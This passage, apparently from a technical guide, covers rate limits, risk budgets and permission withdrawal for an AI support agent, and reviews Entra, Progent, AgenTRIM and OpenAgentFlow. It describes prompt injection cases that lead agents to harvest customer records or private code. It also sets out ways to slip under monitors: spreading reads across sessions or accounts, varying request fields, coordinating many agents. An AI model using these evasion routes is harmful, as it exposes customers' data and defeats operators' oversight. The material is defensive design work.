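A *fixed window* resets the count at set times, such as on the hour. With a limit of ten records an hour, an agent can read ten at 9:59 and another ten at 10:00. A *sliding window* avoids this by storing the time of each read and counting the reads from the past 60 minutes.

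A *token bucket* holds an allowance that refills steadily and that each call spends. (These tokens have nothing to do with access tokens or with the tokens of text that a model receives.) Let *b* be the balance, *β* the capacity of the bucket, *r* the refill rate and *c* the cost of the call. When a call arrives, after a time Δ*t* since the last update, the enforcement point does the following:

1. Set *b* to min(*β*, *b* + *r*Δ*t*).
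2. If *b* ≥ *c*, allow the call and subtract *c* from *b*.
3. Otherwise, refuse the call and leave *b* as it is.

With a capacity of ten and a refill of ten an hour, an agent that has been idle can read ten records at once, then one every six minutes. Over any period of length *t*, it can read at most *β* + *rt* records, where *β* is the capacity and *r* is the refill rate.

| Method, set to "ten an hour" | Most records in any 60 minutes | Most records in two minutes | State to store |
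|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 20 | 20 | One count |
| Sliding window | 10 | 10 | The time of each recent read |
| Token bucket, capacity 10 | 20 | 10 | The balance and the time of the last update |

The bucket suits agents fairly well because their legitimate work comes in bursts. An agent may read several records within seconds and then spend a minute drafting a reply. To guarantee no more than ten calls in any hour, the shop can set both the capacity and the hourly refill to five, though this will block some legitimate bursts. The same rule also works when some calls draw more from the bucket than others, which is how risk budgets work.

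Whichever rule the shop chooses, it has to decide which permissions the agent loses when the rule is triggered. Records the agent has already read stay in its context, so a rule that detects harvesting should hold outgoing email as well as stop further reads.

### Choosing the number

Suppose the shop also gives the agent jobs such as finding everyone whose parcel was on a broken-down van, and that harmless tasks now read four customer records on average. If reads happen independently at a steady average rate, the number per task follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *λ*, the share of harmless tasks that exceed a limit of *k* is

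1 − Σ *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*i* / *i*!, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*.

| Limit | Harmless tasks over the limit | False triggers a day at 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 107 |
| 10 | 0.28% | 14 |
| 12 | 0.027% | 1 or 2 |

One employee could review 14 stopped tasks a day. Lowering the limit from 12 to 8 adds about 105 reviews and protects at most four more records per attacked session, so it seems worthwhile only if the records are unusually sensitive.

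Very large tasks are almost certainly more common in real traffic than the Poisson formula predicts, because tasks differ in kind, a failing tool leads to retries, and an agent that writes its own loop may read a whole list where a person would have read two entries. Suppose 19 tickets in 20 need three records on average, and the other one, from a wholesale buyer with many delivery addresses, needs 23. The overall average is still four, but a limit of ten now stops about 5% of harmless tasks, or 250 a day instead of 14, and nearly all of them come from wholesale buyers. To get back below 14 a day with a single limit, the shop would have to raise it to 31, which would let an attacker take 31 records through any ticket.

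Separate limits work much better. Under the same assumptions, limits of ten calls for ordinary tickets and 40 for wholesale ones give one or two false triggers a day. The shop must take the ticket type from the customer's account, since an attacker can write "wholesale order" in the ticket's text.

Measuring the tail of the distribution is safer than assuming a formula for it. In guidance covered by Help Net Security, AWS and SANS specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. At 5,000 tasks a day, that gives the shop 150,000 tasks, enough to find the level that only one task in a thousand exceeds. According to the article, though, the riskiest agents keep running while the data is collected. A deliberately loose limit, say 100 records, could cover the first month. The baseline may also contain attacks,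 so somebody should look at the largest tasks before treating them as normal.

### Reads spread over many sessions

An attacker who knows about the limit of ten can stay below it. If he files 300 tickets and gets five records from each, he has 1,500 records without setting off the trigger in any session. He can collect individually harmless facts about one person the same way. Session state is erased when each session ends, so the shop needs a count that lasts for days or weeks to detect this.

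A daily total for the whole agent can hide 1,500 extra reads, because normal changes in demand can add more than that. At 5,000 tasks a day with four reads each, the agent averages 20,000 reads a day, so a day that is 10% busier than usual adds 2,000. Such days are common for a shop. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard deviation is about 141 and 1,500 extra reads would stand out by more than ten standard deviations, but this calculation leaves out changes in demand.

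A monthly count for each ticket author is more promising, since few honest customers file 300 tickets in a month. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. The shop could then count reads of records that don't belong to the ticket's author. These are much rarer than reads in general, so an increase would be easier to see. A drawback of long counts is that a customer who reaches a monthly limit in the first week may wait three weeks for it to clear, unless a person steps in.

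### Which calls should share a count

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent request a risk score. Requests that score up to 39 run automatically, those from 40 to 69 go to a person, and those at 70 or above are refused. The starting score depends on the type of action and the sensitivity of the resource. The agent's recent history can add 20 points for a burst of requests within a minute, 15 for repeating the same request within five minutes, and 15 for accumulating refusals over a day.

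Fernandez, who developed the protocol at TraslaIA, tested it on 500 financial requests that each started at 35 points. The same scoring without history approved all 500. With history, the first two ran automatically, the next ones went to a person, and refusals began after 11 actions. Scoring each request separately could not produce this result at any threshold, because the 500th request looks just like the first.

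Another of his experiments exposed a flaw in the then-current version of the system. An agent read public data 11 times in quick succession, and the system approved every read. The agent then requested a transfer involving a sensitive account. On its own, the transfer would have scored 50 and gone to a person for a decision. But the system counted all of the agent's recent requests together, so the 11 reads raised the transfer's score to 70, and the system refused it.

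Fernandez changed the burst rule to keep a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. The public reads no longer affected the transfer, while repeated requests of the same kind were still refused at the same point as before. The support desk could easily have the original problem. An agent that searched the help pages a dozen times for a confused customer might lose issue_refund, although the searches have no bearing on whether the refund is legitimate.

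Narrower counts also make evasion easier. An agent harvesting addresses reads a different record each time, so if each record counts as a separate resource, every read starts a new count and the harvest never looks like a burst. Counting the whole customer database as one resource adds the reads together. Fernandez found a similar gap when he replayed requests. The repetition rule caught identical copies but missed requests that varied the resource field. He also acknowledges that an agent can spread requests over several contexts and stay below the burst limit in each, although three repetitions within one context still trigger escalation to a person.

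A developer ran these scripted tests on his own system. They show that the interference can happen and that separate counts remove it, but not how often it would happen in a working deployment.

The revised version still counts refusals across all of an agent's activities, which seems reasonable for detecting an agent that is probing but can also block legitimate work. In a demonstration with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, injected text led the model to attempt two transfers to an attacker, and the system refused both. It then refused a legitimate $50 transfer because the demonstration placed every account in the most restricted class. This third refusal locked the agent out of everything for five minutes. An attacker could aim to cause such a lockout.

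Counts can also be too narrow if each agent has its own limit, because a group of hundreds then has hundreds of times the allowance of one agent. According to METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a supposedly isolated test took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Fernandez measured this growth in a test of coordinated agents making the same kind of request on a shared resource. Each agent got two approved actions before the system escalated, so a group of *N* agents got 2*N*. At that rate, 1,000 agents would get 2,000 approvals without any of them looking unusual. He proposes adding up refusals by resource across all agents. This would need a store that all the agents share, and it could penalise honest agents on a busy resource. The shop could similarly keep one count of all the records its agents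 read from the customer database.

### Microsoft Entra's agent risk score

The best-known commercial product of this kind judges agents mainly by how they sign in. Microsoft Entra is an identity service that issues the access tokens an agent presents to other systems. It learns what is normal for each agent and flags departures from it, using six signals that Microsoft lists:

- The agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use.
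- It signs in far more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach resources for which it has no authorisation.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky.
- Its activity matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

The signals contribute to a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft's general documentation describes these levels for user accounts and defines them by how confident Microsoft is that somebody has compromised the account. The level therefore doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do, and an agent that could do a lot may have no risk level at all if it behaves as usual.

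An organisation can use the risk level to block an agent through Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies rules before issuing a token. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, risk is the only condition such a rule can use for an agent with its own identity, and a complete block is the only response. A rule can cover chosen resources, but it can't block one operation, such as writing, while allowing another. Microsoft's template blocks agents at the high level and starts in report-only mode, so administrators can see its effects before enforcing it. Microsoft also manages a policy that blocks high-risk agent identities automatically. *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, also from Microsoft, advises organisations to check that this policy is on, because without a policy a flagged agent can keep its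 access indefinitely.

The block is slow compared with a tool call. Entra computes all six agent signals offline, after the activity, and offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, according to Microsoft's general documentation. Microsoft also says that Conditional Access runs only when Entra issues or refreshes a token, although some resources can respond to particular events in near real time. An agent with a valid token could therefore read forty customer records without signing in again, which would leave Entra no new sign-in to count.

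Several kinds of agent fall outside a rule that targets agent identities:

- *Agents acting for a signed-in user.* The token represents the user, so rules for users apply instead. Microsoft describes this as the most common pattern.
- *Agents with their own user accounts.* Some agents have a mailbox and join chats like an employee. They need a separate rule, which Microsoft suggests setting at medium and high risk.
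- *Agents using API keys.* They never ask Entra for a token.
- *Agents outside Entra Agent ID.* The risk signals cover only agents registered on this platform.

Microsoft has made Entra Agent ID generally available, but in June 2026 its documentation still marked the agent risk condition as a preview. That month, Microsoft announced in *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) that licensed plans containing both features would roll out worldwide between July and early August. Entra could help the shop cut off an agent whose credentials someone has stolen and misused over several days. The shop would still need a count at the enforcement point, which can act before the next record reaches the model.

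### Budgets that charge for risk

A hard limit of ten reads blocks the eleventh even if it is no riskier than the tenth. A risk budget instead assigns each action an amount of risk and lets the agent take any mix of actions whose total stays within its allowance. Researchers developed most of this idea for human employees, in work that Parkinson and colleagues trace back to 2004.

That year JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed "risk tokens" for the intelligence agencies. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Riskier forms of access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer ones. JASON suggested that the tokens be renewed each year and that anyone who needed more ask a manager.

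Fuzzy multilevel security, published in 2007, added a zone between "allow" and "deny" where an employee can have access if there is enough budget to cover the estimated risk. A 2008 proposal added a market in which employees could buy risk tokens. A 2010 proposal gave employees a periodic budget for exceptional access and penalised those who used it up.

The most complete design for human users is budget-aware role-based access control, from 2012 and 2013. Users pay for permissions from a budget that expires at the end of each round. More powerful roles cost more, and the price is infinite where separation of duty forbids a combination. Running out triggers an audit, which gives users a reason to economise. Its designers worried that these decisions would burden users, and that users might spend whatever was left just before a round ended. They also found it hard to price every task.

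An agent can compare prices before every call without getting tired, so the first of these problems mostly disappears. But the threat of an audit does not deter an agent, so it can exceed the budget unless something outside the model enforces it.

The Irreversibility Budget, a 2026 proposal for whole fleets of agents, scores each action by the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it and limits the total score over a period of time. An agent that needs to exceed the limit requires a special allocation. This would suit the support desk's refunds and emails. Reading an address has no visible effect to undo, but nobody can make an attacker forget it, so the scores would have to count disclosure as a loss.

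### Elastic least privilege

Most of these budgets shrink when the agent takes an action. In elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues instead deduct from the budget for each minute that an agent holds a permission, whether or not the agent uses it. An agent therefore keeps using up its budget if it holds write access after it has finished with it.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't count against its budget. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a change of policy. The organisation sets a ceiling of forbidden operations and combinations, including the three properties of the Rule of Two. When the agent asks for more, the component that issues credentials first checks the request, together with every permission the session has held, against the ceiling. It refuses any request that violates the ceiling, however much budget remains.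 If the request passes, three factors determine how much of the budget it uses.

The first factor is power, *w*. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and administering 9.

The second is stiffness, *s*, which rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. If the session has a fraction *φ* of the properties in the nearest combination, then *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*). For the Rule of Two's three properties, stiffness is 1.5 when the session has one, 3 when it has two, and would be infinite if it had all three.

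The third is hardening, *h*, which makes repeated requests more expensive. A request made at time *t* has

*h* = 1 + *λ* Σ 2^(−(*t* − *t*ⱼ)/*T*),

where the sum covers all earlier requests, at times *t*ⱼ, including refused ones. (This *λ* is unrelated to the Poisson average.) Each earlier request adds *λ* at first, and its effect halves every *T* minutes.

The cost per minute of everything above the baseline is then

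*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h**w*,

summing over the extra permissions the agent holds. Because *s* multiplies the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling makes all the others dearer too. Splitting a request into small steps doesn't save anything, since the price depends on what the agent holds and not on how it got there, and hardening makes the extra requests cost more.

The budget is a token bucket that continuously refills at *r* tokens per minute and drains at *ρ*, with its balance kept between zero and its capacity. The issuer accepts a request only if the current balance could sustain the new total drain rate for a set number of minutes without any refill. If the balance is too low for a request that the envelope and ceiling would allow, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve a top-up for the requested permissions alone. Each permission also has a maximum lease,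 which in the example is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When the balance reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

This gives a bound that holds whatever the model does. Let *e* be the total weight of the extra permissions held at a given moment. The cost *ρ* is never less than *e*, so over any period of length *t*,

the integral of *e* over the period ≤ the starting balance + *rt* + any top-ups.

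With the example's capacity of 600 and refill of 5 a minute, an agent without top-ups can use at most 900 weight-minutes in an hour, enough to hold 15 extra read permissions for the whole hour. If its session already has two of the three dangerous properties, each permission uses capacity three times as fast, so the agent can hold at most five for the hour.

The bound holds only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer and the labels are correct. Revoking a credential also takes time, and during the delay an agent can exceed the bound by whatever it still holds. The most serious limitation is that holding read_customer_record for one minute counts the same toward the bound whether the agent reads one record or five hundred, so the shop would also need its count of records. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound limits exposure and not harm, because a disclosure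 can take seconds. They recommend putting permissions whose misuse can't be undone under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

Unlike earlier budgets, the proposal also shows the agent, before it chooses a tool, how much of its budget each option would use and how much its unused permissions are using. The agent can give those permissions back at any time. If the issuer refuses a request, it states the reason and suggests an alternative that uses less of the budget, if there is one.

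In the worked example, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a failing build. The session has already been exposed to untrusted text, so its stiffness is 1.5. The assistant first gets read access to the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute, and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then asks for write access. That adds a second dangerous property, which doubles the stiffness to 3, and the total rate rises to about 14 units a minute. The assistant finishes six minutes later and releases both permissions. The whole task uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or 93 units. Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 20 × 12, or 240 units.

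That comparison combines two sources of savings. An assistant that took both permissions at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes would have been charged 144, so about two-thirds of the savings come from releasing permissions promptly. A timer could achieve part of that without showing the model any prices.

The example continues with an attack. While the assistant summarises public issues, an injected instruction tells it to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests read access to one private repository a minute. Hardening raises the rate at which its permissions use up the budget from 3.5 units a minute after the first request to 49.3 after the eighth. The budget can't cover the ninth, and the owner receives a single message that an agent summarising issues wants access to 22 private repositories. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the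 issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

By then the assistant has had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy a good deal of code into its context. The theft fails because the ceiling blocks the pull request that would have published the code, and it would have done so even if none of the budget had been spent. The budget limits how much the agent could collect and produces a useful warning.

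The figures come from a short simulation, not a test of agents. Parkinson and colleagues chose its parameters to make the model's behaviour visible and describe them as illustrative. Nobody has yet measured whether agents respond to the prices. The costs that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added to tool descriptions mostly delayed escalation, but incurring them had no consequences. For elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing four conditions: no signal, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible costs alone, and visible costs with an enforced budget. If only the last condition changed agents' behaviour, the prices would matter mainly as a limit.

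The scheme has the same problem as the session flags for the support agent. Once the agent has access to tickets and customer records, the issuer does not grant it permission to send email, however much budget remains.

### Hard limits or budgets

A hard limit is easy to state in terms of the harm it prevents. A manager can understand the rule "No ticket exposes more than two customers", and an auditor can check it. A budget limits total points, so the harm it allows depends entirely on how many points each action uses. Suppose the shop gives each ticket 20 points and deducts one for a customer record, two for an email and five for a refund. It has then decided, perhaps without noticing, that disclosing 20 addresses is as acceptable as issuing four wrong refunds. An attacker who wants addresses can use the whole budget to get them.

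Hard limits on each tool work less well as the number of tools grows. A coding assistant with 40 tools and a limit of ten calls on each can still make 400 calls. A single low limit on all calls would block legitimate work, because reading a file and deleting a repository would count the same. A budget can limit the total while counting dangerous calls more heavily, and it lets an unusual task use much of the budget on one tool if it uses little on the others.

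A budget may also give an agent time to adjust. An agent that can see its budget running low might choose a route that uses less of it or finish the essential part first, whereas one that is suddenly refused may try a more powerful tool, as many models did in ToolPrivBench. This advantage depends on the model planning sensibly, which remains untested. Showing how much of the budget each resource uses can also help an attacker, since a resource that uses more is probably worth stealing.

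The shop has five tools and a fairly predictable job, so hard limits are the better starting point. They should cap the number of distinct customers, emails and refunds per ticket, with further limits over a longer period for each ticket author and for the whole database. A budget makes more sense for an assistant whose tasks vary too much for anyone to set a normal number of calls for each tool. Even then, irreversible actions should have their own limits, because a token bucket is full after a quiet period, and an attacker needs to use it up only once to do permanent damage.

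## Withdrawing permissions from a running agent

Before a trigger fires, the operator needs to have decided which permissions the agent will lose and which component will enforce the loss. The permissions removed determine how much legitimate work the agent can still finish, and the enforcing component determines how soon the restriction takes effect. Any delay matters because an agent can do a lot of damage before a cancelled token stops working.

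### Seven restrictions in order of severity

| Restriction | Example at the support desk | Trigger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict arguments or destinations | Allow email only to the customer whose record the agent has read | A sensitive read, if the shop knows who may receive the data |
| Require approval | Hold each refund for a member of staff | An untrusted read, if honest work often needs the tool |
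| Make access read-only | Withdraw send_email and issue_refund together | An untrusted read in a session with many tools that change state |
| Remove a tool | Withdraw read_customer_record | A count of customers above its limit |
| Block outgoing traffic | Cut the agent's machine off from the internet | Untrusted and sensitive reads, if the agent can run code |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's database token | Signs that someone has stolen the token or taken over the agent's software |
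| Stop the task | End the agent's loop and keep its logs | A runaway loop or a confirmed attack |

The order is only approximate, since removing search_help_pages would disrupt the agent's work less than making the whole session read-only. A trigger also shouldn't apply the measures in order from the top. If someone has stolen the database token, restricting send_email won't stop them from using it without the agent, so the right response is to revoke the token. Entra's automatic block on high-risk agents is a slow form of revocation.

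OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for company security teams, recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected and then verifying that any work started with it is contained. It also recommends limiting automated responses to well-bounded actions that the organisation has approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

How severe a restriction can be also depends on how often its trigger fires during legitimate work. The support agent reads an untrusted ticket in every session, so the shop must be able to tolerate the resulting restriction all day. The shop can tolerate stopping the task when a count exceeds a level that only one legitimate task in a thousand reaches.

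Restricting the destination suits the support desk particularly well. After the agent has read both a ticket and a customer record, the enforcement point could keep send_email available but accept only the address on file for that customer. Once the session has read two customers' records, it could reject every address. Like the reader lists in FIDES, this lets an honest customer get her answer but keeps the victim's details from the attacker. The attacker could still make the agent send the victim a misleading email in the shop's name, so the shop might also forbid links to other sites.

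Removing a tool is cruder and can cause self-revocation. Blocking all outgoing traffic covers even channels that nobody labelled, such as the ping command in Claude Code.

### Where to enforce a restriction

| Place | Information available there | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The full context and every tool the software offers | Code that the agent runs outside that software, or a compromise of the software |
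| Tool gateway | The name, arguments and result of each call that passes through | Built-in tools, and any credential the agent can use directly |
| Credential issuer | Who requests which permission, and when | Tokens already issued, and API keys that never expire |
| Resource | The exact record or payment, and the resource's own rules | The same data held in another system or already in the context |
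| Network | Destinations and the amount of traffic | Permitted destinations, such as the company's mail service |

The software that runs the agent's loop is the easiest place to add a check, but OpenAI's guide warns that this software doesn't provide isolation by itself. If the agent can run shell commands on the same machine, a command may reach the network without going through the check.

A gateway between the agent and its tools is harder to tamper with than a checker inside the agent's software, but it may receive fewer of the calls. The policy checker in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works in either position. Developers can add it to the agent's software as a library by changing a few lines of code, which allows it to cover built-in tools. They can also run it as a separate proxy for existing products they can't modify, but it then doesn't cover built-in tools that bypass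 the proxy.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment system should enforce the limit on refunds, since every refund must go through it, whichever agent makes the request. Microsoft similarly advises that tools and services re-check an agent's rights on each call rather than rely on an earlier component's check.

Those checks can't replace the gateway, because the payment system has no record that the agent read a hostile ticket a minute earlier. The gateway handles every tool's results, so it is the natural place to keep session state and apply triggers. The resource and the network can enforce fixed limits that hold even when the gateway fails.

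### Why the record must stay outside the model

An agent under an attacker's influence can't report reliably on what it has read, and even an honest one can lack the information. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The sales agent never accessed the payroll system, so asking it where the figures came from would not help.

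OpenAgentFlow intercepts each action after an agent chooses it but before it takes effect. It converts clicks, API requests and tool calls into a common format that records the session, the agent, the kind of action, its target and its content. When a monitored source returns a protected value, such as a phone number from an address book, its enforcement point stores the value with its source. If any agent in the session later puts that number in an email, the enforcement point can match it to the stored value.

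Agents may attach their own notes about where data came from, but these notes can't determine decisions made under the fixed rules. Chen and colleagues tested this restriction with 20 cases, including forged notes and notes that had lost their source information. The system handled 19 correctly.

Checks run in four stages. The first applies explicit rules about tools and targets, and the second looks for protected values. If these are inconclusive, a third stage assesses the action's meaning, and a final review decides the hard cases. The first two stages each took less than half a millisecond in 99% of checks, so most of the delay comes from the last two.

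On 300 cases that Chen and colleagues constructed, OpenAgentFlow missed 8 of 172 attacks and blocked 10 of 128 harmless actions, for 282 correct decisions. AgentSpec, an existing rule checker, made 279 correct decisions when the researchers gave it the session history. Once a checker has that history, the rest of OpenAgentFlow's design seems to add little accuracy on these cases.

A public benchmark of 1,220 recorded agent actions gives a better idea of performance on cases the researchers didn't write:

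| Method | Unsafe actions missed, of 352 | Safe actions stopped, of 868 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow, with Qwen3.8-27B as final reviewer | 12 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B reviewing every action | 5 | 99 |

The model alone missed fewer attacks than OpenAgentFlow, but it interfered with legitimate work almost six times as often. OpenAgentFlow sent 41% of actions to the model, including nearly all the unsafe ones.

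In a live test on an Android emulator, the system blocked only 82.5% of attacks across 98 traced runs. It can miss a protected value that an agent has disguised, and it can treat a harmless number as protected. A session flag avoids the problem of disguised values, so the shop could keep the flag and use value matching to add restrictions.

### Progent narrows a policy automatically

Progent's policies are lists of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow send_email only when the recipient is a particular customer. Anything the rules don't mention is forbidden, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data.

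The policy can then change after each tool call:

1. A model decides whether the call might justify an update. It receives the user's request and the call but not the result, so injected text in the result can't influence this decision.
2. If an update seems necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, searches for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse.
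4. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. If one does, the update needs approval.

Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* without approval only if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the next policy adds those tools and needs approval. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent automatically restricts posts to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy model responds by adding send_email, the addition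 can't take effect without approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of agents under attack, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both. The researchers had set Progent to approve every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user.

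On AgentDojo, keeping the first policy unchanged for the whole task reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so choosing permissions at the start accounts for most of the improvement. Refusing every expansion was slightly more secure than approving them all. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, though this assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests such reviews would be infrequent.

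Progent's guarantee covers only updates that widen permissions. It doesn't force the policy model to narrow permissions after a sensitive read, so the shop would still need a trigger based on labels. A harmful update can also count as a narrowing. Suppose the support agent's first policy allows email to any address, and the injected note causes the policy model to restrict email to the attacker's address. The solver would accept the new policy because it allows fewer calls than the old one. The shop can prevent this by restricting email to the customer's authenticated address in the first policy.

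*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's model-written updates for relying on prompt engineering, and recommends that a separate model evaluate each update in isolation from the agent. The solver limits which permissions a manipulated update can add, but the update could still leave in place permissions that should be removed. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, three attacks on the update process raised the attack success rate only slightly.

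An agent can sometimes continue its task after a call is refused. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal and repeats the original request. The researchers used the message by default. A clear explanation may help an agent finish the legitimate part of its task, but the ToolPrivBench results are a reason to check whether it tries a more powerful tool instead.

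### AgenTRIM filters tools at each step

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the agent's set of tools again at every step. Before deployment, it checks which tools the agent has and sorts them into low and high risk. By default, it classes read-only tools as low risk and tools that change something as high risk.

During a task, the agent proposes one or more calls, and AgenTRIM decides which tools to make available:

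- If all the proposed tools are low risk, the agent gets the full low-risk set.
- If all are high risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk set and has to request the high-risk calls again later.

A second model must then approve each high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. Another model call produces this summary from the user's request, the agent's calls so far and their results.

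This filter doesn't respond to what the agent has read. If the support agent proposes only send_email, the filter makes that tool available even if the session contains a customer record. Only the second model can then stop the email. Its summary draws on tool results, so an attacker's text might influence that decision too.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on 629 AgentDojo attacks, also with GPT-4o. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, averaged over five runs. Without attacks, the protected agent completed 77.1% of tasks, compared with 71.1% for the unprotected agent, perhaps because the progress summary kept the protected agent from repeating the same call. The protection made tasks take about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

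Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers removed the summary or the second model, so the filter alone doesn't explain the result. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded 24.3% of the time in one study and 39.9% in the other, on nominally the same benchmark.

Most of the remaining successful attacks came from one injection, which told the agent to visit a website. The tool for opening web pages counts as read-only, so no second model checked the call, and the attack worked about half the time. The attacker's goal in that test was the visit itself, but in real use an agent could put a customer's address in the URL it requests and send it to whoever runs the site. A "read-only" restriction therefore has to block reads from destinations an outsider controls.

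Treating every tool as high risk would have closed this gap, but the agent completed substantially fewer tasks that way. The shop could instead move individual tools to the high-risk group. For the support agent, read_customer_record would be an obvious candidate, because AgenTRIM would by default let it read any number of records without review.

### Why revocation takes time

The number of calls an agent can make after a trigger fires is its rate of calls multiplied by the delay before the restriction takes effect. At two calls a second, the figures are:

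| Delay | Calls admitted |
|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds | About 10 |
| 30 seconds | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 600 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 60 minutes | 7,200 |

If each call can return ten customer records, a 30-second delay could expose 600 customers.

Much of the delay in withdrawing permissions comes from tokens and cached decisions. A service may accept a token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, or may reuse an earlier decision to save time. If a token can't be revoked and has 15 minutes left, the agent can keep using it until it expires. The leases in elastic least privilege limit this delay because permissions lapse even if nobody revokes them.

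*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tests a broker that verifies an agent's certificate before executing a request. The broker checked for revocations every five seconds and stored each result for five seconds. After a revocation, it began rejecting every request within 5.2 seconds, and in 2.6 seconds on average. In a separate test, the broker lost contact with the revocation service and refused requests once its stored result expired. Refusing is safer, but it means a network fault would also block legitimate requests.

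Checking each token with its issuer every time it is used shortens the delay before a withdrawal takes effect, but adds a network request to every call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares this with issuing tokens that last about five minutes, and describes the extra request as acceptable in most cases. Short-lived tokens need less infrastructure, but an agent could still make 600 calls with a newly issued one before it expires.

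For a fast agent, limiting the number of operations a credential allows works better than giving it a short lifetime, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). A credential limited to ten reads can't be used for an eleventh, however late the revocation arrives. A component that the agent can't bypass must count the reads.

Calls already in progress are another source of delay. The shop can delete an email that is waiting in a queue but can't recall one that has reached the attacker. The result of a call may also be uncertain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose purchase request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so trying again could buy a second item. The support agent could also pay a refund twice. The gateway should treat the allowance as used until it receives confirmation that the first payment failed.

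Parallel calls can pass a check before the session state changes. For the trigger that restricts email after a sensitive read, the gateway can prevent a leak by updating the state before it gives the record to the agent. An email requested at the same time as the record can't contain it, and any email the agent writes afterwards is checked against the new rule. The problem returns if the shop runs several gateways with separate copies of the state. One may have recorded the read while another still allows the email, so all the gateways need to check and update the same store.

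Numerical limits also need a shared data store. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a second purchasing example in which the user wants one item, but two agents buy one each because the limit of one applies to each agent separately.

A gateway that checks the session's current state on every call can apply a new restriction to the next call. Withdrawal takes longer when the agent or another service holds credentials that work without the gateway. Keeping the credentials in the gateway and giving the agent only the results of its calls therefore speeds up withdrawal more than shortening the credentials' lifetimes does.

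### Stopping work and revoking authority

Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, and an emergency may require both. OpenAI notes that ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway. A trusted credential service can refuse to issue new tokens, but responders still have to deal with those it issued earlier.

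Suppose the support agent has asked the database to export every order from the past year. If the shop stops the agent, the database keeps preparing the file. Revoking the agent's token may not stop the export either, because the database already checked the token when it accepted the job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem for scheduled jobs, tokens created from other tokens, and operations that no longer check the token when they take effect. It proposes a protocol that records everything that began with the original grant and treats each item as still open until it can confirm that the item has ended.

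The shop could sensibly close the gateway to the session first, since this takes effect immediately. It can then stop the agent's loop, revoke the credentials and cancel queued emails, exports and refunds. Finally, somebody should check the database and mail server for any actions that finished in the meantime.

Few triggers justify this whole sequence. If a session has read one ticket and one customer record, restricting email is enough. If forty customer records have already gone to an unknown address, the shop should stop the work and revoke the agent's permissions at the same time. Microsoft advises organisations to test revocation and recovery, including disabling the agent's identity and undoing unwanted changes, as they would any other feature.

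### What AWS's guidance leaves to the builder

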